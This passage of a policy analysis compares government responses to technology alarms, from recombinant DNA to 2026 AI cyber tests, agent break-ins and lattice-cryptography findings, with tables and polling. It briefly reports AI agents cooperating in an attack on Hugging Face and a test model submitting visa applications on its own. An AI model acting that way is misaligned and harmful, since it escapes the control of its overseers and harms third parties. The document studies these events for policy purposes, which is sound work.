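|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its true success rate on this network is therefore probably at least 74 per cent. The models received a goal and no other guidance. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute.

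AISI acknowledged several limits to the test. It had switched off the models' safeguards. Automatic protection was running on the simulated computers, but no person or AI was there to respond to alerts. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent patches. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, so it differs from most company networks in ways that could make an attack easier or harder.

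The absence of defenders matters most, as it did in the tests of Mythos. A bank's security team has many chances to notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. A company that buys good security software but leaves it unattended over the weekend is in much the same position as Zero Energy.

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published the same day, told every organization to reconsider its risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarizes the advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours. A week earlier, the agency had described attackers using cheap models to exploit old mistakes, while the December advice concerned models that most attackers could not yet use without safeguards. Together, the two statements are a sensible warning, because open models tend to catch up and networks take a long time to repair.

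### From a "hoax" to a task force

President Trump's public position on AI changed several times that autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with AI companies, and on 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI.

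According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton chairs the group, and its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. The study is to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and control of the models themselves. The members discussed no new laws or rules.

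They did warn companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for developers to report hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems early. This would be useful, since the summer's incidents became public only when companies chose to disclose them. But the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, and a company may hesitate to report its failures to an official of a department it is fighting in court. California's SB 53 already required large developers to report serious incidents.

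In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two remarks are largely compatible, because Trump accepted that the government should respond to incidents but consistently preferred promises and informal pressure to binding rules.

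Regulators and state lawyers went further with existing laws. According to CBS News, the FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could ask whether a company had promised customers more safety than it delivered. Anthropic acknowledged that the investigation might lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

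On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's claim that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot". Whether the attack was foreseeable is likely to be a central question. California can argue that developers had warned for years about models that escape human control, while OpenAI can argue that nobody had seen hundreds of agents cooperate like this before.

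Both cases depend on the July incident or others like it. Mythos's test results had frightened finance ministers in April, but they had harmed no one on whose behalf a state could sue. After a real break-in, officials could use existing consumer and safety law without waiting for new legislation.

### Two warnings about encryption

The last alarm of the period was about mathematics. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on *lattice cryptography*, with results that an internal Claude model had found and proofs that a computer had checked. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that most of the internet uses. NIST has therefore approved replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

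Both depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy with the right description of the grid and should be practically impossible without it. Designers often use *structured* lattices, whose repeating patterns keep the keys short. Cryptographers have long worried that the patterns might also help an attacker.

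Three of the papers support the security of some kinds of lattice system. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in *quasi-polynomial* time, which means that the number of steps grows much more slowly with the problem's size, n, than it would for an exponential method. For illustration, an exponential method might need 2ⁿ steps, while a quasi-polynomial one might need 2 to the power of (log₂ n)². For n = 1,024, the first needs 2¹⁰²⁴ steps and the second 2¹⁰⁰. This is a huge theoretical improvement, but 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, still far too many steps to carry out, so a result can alarm mathematicians without putting banks at risk.

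The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, published an *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) almost at once. The panel found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. It expected the attack to improve but still advised organizations to continue moving to the new systems. That advice makes sense because the older systems are already known to fail against a quantum computer, and a spy can record encrypted messages today to read later. On 3 December NIST announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

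In the same week, American officials urged a faster switch to the new standards because of different, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The two stories were easy to confuse because both involved new attacks and advice to adopt the new standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that they were separate, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

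Outsiders could check only Anthropic's warning, because the company had published its proofs. Cryptographers could say within days which systems the attack affected. The officials kept their discoveries secret, presumably to avoid helping attackers while vulnerable systems were still in use. But they did say how urgent they thought the danger was, which had been unclear after the Treasury meeting in April.

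## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The agent break-ins of July 2026 had a real victim, and officials had detailed records of them, yet the government took far longer to respond to them than to Mythos, which had harmed nobody. Government responses were just as uneven in earlier cases. The table splits the eight cases into sixteen episodes and gives the time from the public start of each alarm to the first official step beyond a hearing.

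| Episode | Trigger | Who raised the alarm | Harm by then? | First official step | Instrument | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Warning | Biologists | No | 7 months | Conditions on research grants | Relaxed in 1979, but kept |
| Cambridge, 1976 | Planned laboratory | Biologists and the mayor | No | 2 weeks | Moratorium, then city ordinance | Ordinance lasted |
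| *WarGames* and the 414s, 1983 | Film, then break-ins | The president and the press | Some | About 15 months | Presidential directive; computer crime law | NSA lost its civilian role after about 3 years; law extended in 1986 |
| Morris worm, 1988 | Harm | Network users | Yes | Weeks | New response team, CERT | Lasted |
| PGP, 1991 | Free release | Intelligence officials | None shown | About 2 years | Existing export controls | Case closed in 1996; most limits gone by 2000 |
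| SATAN, 1995 | Planned release | Network users and the press | No | 2 days before release | Published advice | No rule followed |
| Spyware, 2011 | Harm | Human rights groups | Yes | About 2 years | International export list | Narrowed in 2017 |
| H5N1 papers, 2011 | Demonstration | The researcher and a federal board | No | 3 months | Request to journals; conditions on grants | Request dropped after 3 months; conditions repeatedly replaced |
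| Laboratory accidents, 2014 | Accidents | Scientists | Near misses | Months | Pause in funding | Ended in 2017 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Warning | OpenAI | No | None | None | – |
| Drug-design software, 2022 | Demonstration | Its users | No | None | None | – |
| Chatbots and weapons, 2023 | Release of ChatGPT, then warnings | Developers and scientists | No | 5 months in Britain, 11 in the US | Testing institutes; duty to report | Institutes renamed and kept; duty revoked within 15 months |
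| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Harm | Anthropic | Yes | None | None | – |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Demonstration and warning | Anthropic, then finance officials | No | Same day | Warning to banks, then voluntary tests | In use |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Reported bypass | Amazon | No | 1 day | Export control letter | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| Agent break-ins, July 2026 | Harm | OpenAI | Yes | 11 weeks | Task force; consumer protection law | Undecided |

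In ten of the sixteen episodes, the alarm began before anyone could identify any harm. These ten include the four with the fastest responses, Fable 5, Mythos, SATAN and the Cambridge laboratory, while victims of spyware waited about two years for an international agreement. The fast responses were quicker partly because they required little government work. Arranging a meeting with bankers takes a few telephone calls, but 41 countries had to agree on the wording on spyware. The response times also depend on when the count begins. Officials had known about Mythos for about four weeks when Anthropic announced it, and biologists had voted to warn the National Academy of Sciences 13 months before their public letter of 1974.

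Governments moved fastest for people who could speak directly to a decision-maker. Cambridge residents could go to their own council, and the experts who cleaned up after the Morris worm knew the Pentagon agency that had paid for the network. Bank chiefs meet Treasury officials regularly, and Amazon telephoned the administration. Dissidents in Libya had to rely on human rights groups to persuade foreign governments. But access cannot explain why an alarm starts, because the bankers had access long before April 2026.

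### Three pairs of AI announcements

Comparing similar events with different results is a better way to look for causes. OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 both withheld a model for fear of misuse, and both announcements made headlines around the world. Only Anthropic's announcement, about Mythos, led governments to act, so withholding a model and attracting publicity are not enough to cause a government response.

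The GPT-2 case fits Kasperson and colleagues' account poorly, because it had heavy coverage, disputes among experts and dramatic presentation, but no regulation followed. Kingdon's account fits better, because in 2019 no government had a worked-out proposal for controlling the release of language models or an agency that could test them. By 2026 both Britain and the United States had testing bodies.

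The comparison provides little evidence about the importance of capability, because the two models had so little in common. GPT-2 wrote passable English, while Mythos could take over a simulated company network. The people at risk from GPT-2 were readers of fake news, who are too numerous and scattered to seek a meeting with the Treasury secretary, as some of those at risk from Mythos could.

Anthropic's announcements of November 2025 and April 2026 are a closer match, since they came less than five months apart, under the same president and with the same testing agencies in place. In November the company reported that a foreign state had used its model to break into real organizations. In April it reported mostly what a model could do in tests. Birkland's work suggests that actual harm should bring the stronger response, but Congress held a hearing about the November announcement and the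 Treasury summoned the banks about the April one.

This is consistent with Birkland's theory if the November report was a poor focusing event. It created no emergency for officials, and no organized group was waiting to use the news. The April announcement created an urgent task with a rough deadline, because defenders had to fix the flaws before other developers caught up. The espionage report may also have made officials more willing to believe the company the next time.

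Capability may also explain some of the difference. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, the newsletter writer foxphilip describes a "threshold effect", in which the risk had built up for years while people dismissed each sign of it as just a test score. AI had found a zero-day as early as 2024, but Mythos was the first model to make this ability widely known.

Steady, modest improvement at each step of an attack can suddenly turn a model that almost never finishes into one that often does. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like the one in AISI's first simulated network, and a model must complete them all. If it succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, it will finish about 3 attacks in 100. At 95 per cent it will finish about 19, and at 98 per cent about 52. These figures are only an illustration, because real models can retry a failed step. A finished attack is also much easier to explain to a finance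 minister than a rise in the average number of steps completed.

GPT-5.5 did as well on AISI's first network as the first tested version of Mythos, and it was a potential threat to the same banks. OpenAI launched it without restricting it to a small group of defenders, yet no alarm comparable to that over Mythos followed.

The calm over GPT-5.5 is what Kasperson and colleagues would expect, because the novelty had worn off. The Copenhagen School can explain it too, because nobody with authority presented the model as an emergency. But the alarm over Mythos may also have included GPT-5.5. Officials were already discussing an order that would cover all such models, so another urgent meeting would have achieved little.

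### Which causes survive the comparison?

The next table sets out the likely causes for all four announcements. Several entries are matters of judgement.

| Possible cause | GPT-2 | Espionage report | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large new capability | No | Unclear | Yes | Little beyond Mythos |
| Senior officials repeated the warning | No | One senator | Treasury secretary and Fed chair | No |
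| Threatened group had access to ministers | No | Victims unnamed | Yes | Yes |
| Agency ready to test or advise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government open to AI regulation | Little interest | No | No | Beginning to be |
| Earlier warnings about AI and hacking | Few | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government alarm | No | Slight | Yes | No separate alarm |

A ready agency and earlier warnings were both present in November 2025, but they were not enough. Political sympathy was not necessary either, because the Trump administration was still fighting state AI laws a few months before Mythos. Politics had more effect on the form of the response. In 2023 President Biden required developers to report their test results, while in 2026 President Trump asked them to provide their models voluntarily.

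Mythos differs from the other cases most in the standing of the people who repeated the warning. This difference best fits the Copenhagen School's account, but Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell also had reason to speak up, because they had been warned about an unusually capable model and the banks they supervise were obvious targets. Most plausibly, the model's capability gave Anthropic something to demonstrate, and the two trusted officials then turned a company's claim into a matter for governments. Four announcements are too few to establish whether the capability or the officials' involvement would have been enough alone.

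Anthropic's commercial interest does not explain the difference, because it had one in November as well. foxphilip doubted that a company would spend more than $1 billion training a model and hold it back just for publicity. But Anthropic released a similar model to the public 63 days later, which weakens this argument. foxphilip also noted that neither AISI nor Powell is known for hype. AISI's view should count for more, because it tested the model, whereas Powell had to rely on what others told him.

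### What the public thought

In April 2026 the rise in concern was almost entirely among officials. The best evidence is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports two surveys of American adults, one finished before the Mythos announcement and one begun ten weeks after it. Most respondents answered both. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of nearly 5 points. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78 per cent in the spring and 76 per cent in the summer.

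Other pollsters have each asked the same question for years. The Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports whether people think AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers support for more or less regulation.

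| Answer | Before Mythos | After Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (22–28 June 2026; 3,488 adults) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65% (17 February–20 March 2026; 1,330 adults) | 68% (16 June–19 July 2026; 1,320 adults) |
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42% (same survey) | 39% (same survey) |
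| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 49% (same survey) | 61% (same survey) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |

The largest change in opinion in the spring and summer was about data centres, which people living nearby can see. Gallup's question shows a clear rise in pessimism, but the figures are yearly, so they can't show whether the rise happened in April, and the result was almost the same as in 2023. The big jump in Pew's series came much earlier. The share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, to 52 per cent by August 2023, and has hardly changed since.

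Americans were also worried about AI-assisted attacks before they had heard of Mythos. Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that 85 per cent of 1,509 adults surveyed from 30 July to 4 August 2025 were at least somewhat concerned. The scale probably raised that figure by offering three degrees of concern and only one answer for people with none, but 58 per cent were very or extremely concerned. According to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025), nearly nine in ten thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes a Fox News poll that December in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China.

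The Mythos announcement doesn't seem to have changed most people's priorities. From 17 to 20 April, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether AI helped or hurt various parts of life. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports that voters were most negative about its effect on privacy and jobs, though the list did not include cyberattacks. Days later, half of 2,000 adults did not know who ran Anthropic, according to Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is*.

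A month later, Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 77 per cent of 1,002 voters told Fox News it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. The result shows that voters would have accepted stronger action than they got, but it cannot show a rise because Fox had not asked the same question in its April or December reports. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), an advocacy group's online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, 65 per cent wanted the government to require reviews of the most advanced models before release. Only 22 per cent preferred voluntary reviews, which Trump had ordered the week before.

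Wording greatly affects such results. When AIPI set out arguments for and against government testing before asking about it, 59 per cent supported it. In May, ARI, another advocacy group, asked 750 Republican voters whether the government should be able to delay a model if national security experts had determined that it posed a serious threat. *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) puts support at 81 per cent, but the question assumed that the experts had already found the danger.

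Concern probably grew in the autumn, after the break-ins by AI agents. Reuters published *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) on 22 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of 2,140 adults surveyed from 24 to 28 September held that view, and that 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well. The growth was uneven. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45 per cent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

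Even then, some measures of public concern barely changed. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53 per cent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. They were more worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents acting by themselves (33 per cent), although the agents had been in the news all summer.

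The public neither led officials in April nor followed them closely. Most Americans had wanted more caution for some time, so the administration had a receptive audience when it changed course, but no new rise in public worry forced the change. Some polls came too late to show whether the public or officials moved first. The Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* asked people to judge a White House change of policy that the press had already reported.

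### Old powers and the wrong targets

In most of the episodes that led to restrictions, the government used a power it already held. NIH could attach conditions to its grants, and the State Department could classify encryption as a munition. Biden based his reporting requirement on a law from the Korean War. After the agent break-ins, the FTC used consumer protection law.

An existing legal power already has staff, penalties and usually some court rulings behind it, and officials can use it without a vote. In Kingdon's terms, it is at least as ready as any new proposal. Congress, by contrast, passed no law after the alarms over recombinant DNA, chatbots or AI espionage.

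The disadvantage is that each power is still limited by its original purpose. Conditions on grants do not apply to private laboratories. Export law can distinguish Americans from foreigners but not careful users from dangerous ones. Consumer law is useful against a company that misled its customers but much less useful against one that disclosed a risk.

Rules built this way have repeatedly hindered defenders and researchers. The limits on exported encryption left many Americans using browsers with weak encryption. In 2015 the draft rule on hacking tools would have made it harder to warn a manufacturer privately about a flaw. The Dutch government demanded a licence for a bird flu paper that American advisers had already cleared. NIH's suspension in 2025 stopped projects on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public. The letter about Fable 5 cut off AISI's British testers and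 Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

Bad drafting caused some of this, but the harder problem is that defenders need the same methods as attackers. The Wassenaar members eventually had to exempt people who report vulnerabilities. Restricting named companies, as the Commerce Department did with NSO Group, avoids having to define a dangerous tool, but it works only after a company has earned a bad reputation. Project Glasswing approved trusted users in advance. This protected defenders better than the Fable letter did, but it excluded capable people whom Anthropic did not know or choose.

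### What lasted

Most outright bans and broad claims of authority were short-lived. The advisory board's request to redact the H5N1 papers lasted about three months, and the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. The reporting duty Biden imposed lasted less than 15 months. The NSA's authority over civilian computers and the pause in funding for risky virus research each lasted about three years.

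Bodies that advise, test or coordinate have lasted much better. CERT was still issuing warnings seven years after the Morris worm, and Cambridge still has a biosafety committee. NIST kept its responsibility for civilian computer security. AISI and CAISI both survived a change of government and a change of name. These cases support Downs, who expected such institutions to persist.

People restricted by a ban have a constant reason to oppose it, while a testing body has few opponents and soon gains users who would not want to lose it. A policy's legal form also affects how easily it can be undone. Trump could revoke Biden's executive order on his own, but Congress had to pass an act to take responsibility for the security of civilian government computers away from the NSA.

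Two restrictions lasted longer than this pattern would suggest. The computer crime law has survived for four decades, probably because its main targets, people who break into computers, have no respectable lobby. Strict encryption controls lasted more than eight years after PGP's release. The NSA valued them, and much of the harm fell on ordinary users who did not know that their software was weak. The encryption controls are the best example here of the Copenhagen School's claim that security powers can outlast public interest, while the Fable letter is the clearest counterexample.

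However, a body can last without being effective, and it may last partly because it has too little power to bother anyone. CERT could never make anyone install a patch, and officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports for a time.

### Exaggerated threats and prevented harm

Some scholars think the alarm itself is often the problem. *Loving the Cyber Bomb* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) makes the best-known case for this view in computer security. It defines *threat inflation* as attempts by powerful people to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. It argues that American politicians were describing cyberattacks much as the Bush administration had described Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion, with frightening language and little evidence that the public could check.

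One of their examples was a warning from a Washington think tank's commission that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. They pointed out that a probe is like trying a doorknob to see whether the door is locked, and does not show that anyone got in. They also objected to circular evidence. Senators had justified a security bill with newspaper stories about hackers in the power grid, but those stories relied on anonymous officials. Contractors who sold security to the government had an obvious interest in prolonging the fear.

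Brito and Watkins accepted that real threats existed and that regulation might sometimes be right. They wanted the government to publish evidence first, then ask whether companies already had enough reason to protect themselves. A company that loses its own secrets suffers most of the harm, so it has good reason to spend on security. The case for regulation is stronger when an infected computer attacks other people, because its owner may hardly notice.

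In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, the communication scholar Sean Lawson drew on military history and disaster research to conclude that stories in which a cyberattack causes society to collapse are unrealistic. He thought they also lead to bad policy by encouraging military and centralized control. He preferred repairing and modernizing systems so that they recover quickly when something goes wrong. The Technology Liberation Front's *Prophecies of Doom & the Politics of Fear in Cybersecurity Debates* (2011) argues that repeated panics make it harder for the public to take anyone seriously, even when a warning is real.

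*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply from Princeton's CITP, agrees that contractors were chasing money and that officials kept too much secret. But it argues that researchers had been discussing the problem long before the contractors arrived, and that a danger can be real even when people profit from it. In response to the doorknob comparison, it says that anyone whose door is tried thousands of times a day probably lives in a bad neighbourhood. It also notes that governments pay for counter-espionage without demanding an exact count of foreign spies.

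Seen from 2026, both sides look partly right. The warnings about Mythos had some of the circularity that Brito and Watkins disliked. Anthropic briefed officials, the officials warned bankers, newspapers reported the warning, and foreign central bankers who could not test the model grew alarmed. Yet Anthropic also described patched flaws that anyone could examine, and AISI ran its own tests. The June letter about Fable 5 falls much further short of Brito and Watkins's standard, because officials published no evidence that the bypass gave attackers anything new.

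The sceptics' advice has held up better than their forecasts. *AI and Cyber*, from the British defence institute RUSI, claims that the real threat to cyber security was exaggeration, not AI. That is hard to defend after the break-ins at Hugging Face and the rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn. But British officials found that those attackers were using old weaknesses, so Lawson's recommendation to maintain and repair ordinary systems was sound, even if he underestimated how soon attackers would make it urgent.

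The lack of a disaster is poor evidence that a warning was exaggerated, because people may have acted on the warning. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack that would cost $10 billion, and $100 million of repairs would halve that chance. The repairs would reduce the average loss by $500 million, so they are well worth making. But even without them there would be a 90 per cent chance of no attack, so critics could later call the money wasted.

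People can use this reasoning to excuse any false alarm, so it needs a test. The most useful test is to look at what happened when people ignored the warning or dropped the precautions. The good safety record of recombinant DNA after NIH relaxed its rules suggests the original risk estimates were too high. The attacks on unpatched decoy servers in October 2026 support the warning about PHP, but they do not show how many real sites would have suffered.

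SATAN is harder to judge because there is no good count of break-ins, and Mythos is harder still. No catastrophe followed the wider release of GPT-5.5, but that release is an imperfect test because the model had safeguards and many companies had spent the spring fixing flaws. A better test would count attacks on similar organizations that did and did not patch.

### Few cases, and dramatic ones

Sixteen episodes are too few to separate half a dozen possible causes. They are also not a fair sample, because people remember dramatic cases such as recombinant DNA and the Morris worm, and nobody keeps a list of the dual-use technologies that passed without notice. If most of those technologies also had worried inventors and well-connected potential victims, those features would do little to explain when alarm breaks out. GPT-2, the drug-design software and GPT-5.5 are somewhat useful as comparisons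 because governments did not treat them as emergencies, but all three still attracted enough attention to leave a record.

The episodes are not independent either. People who worked on GPT-2 later founded Anthropic, Katie Moussouris appears in the disputes over both hacking tools and Fable 5, and NIST inherited work from two of the alarms. Most of the governments involved were American, though Britain set up its AI taskforce six months before Biden signed his order. The preference for executive orders and existing powers may therefore owe more to a divided Congress than to dual-use technology.

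There has been little time to see whether the newest measures work. Trump's voluntary testing order was six months old in December 2026, and the Super Intelligence Force had not finished its work.
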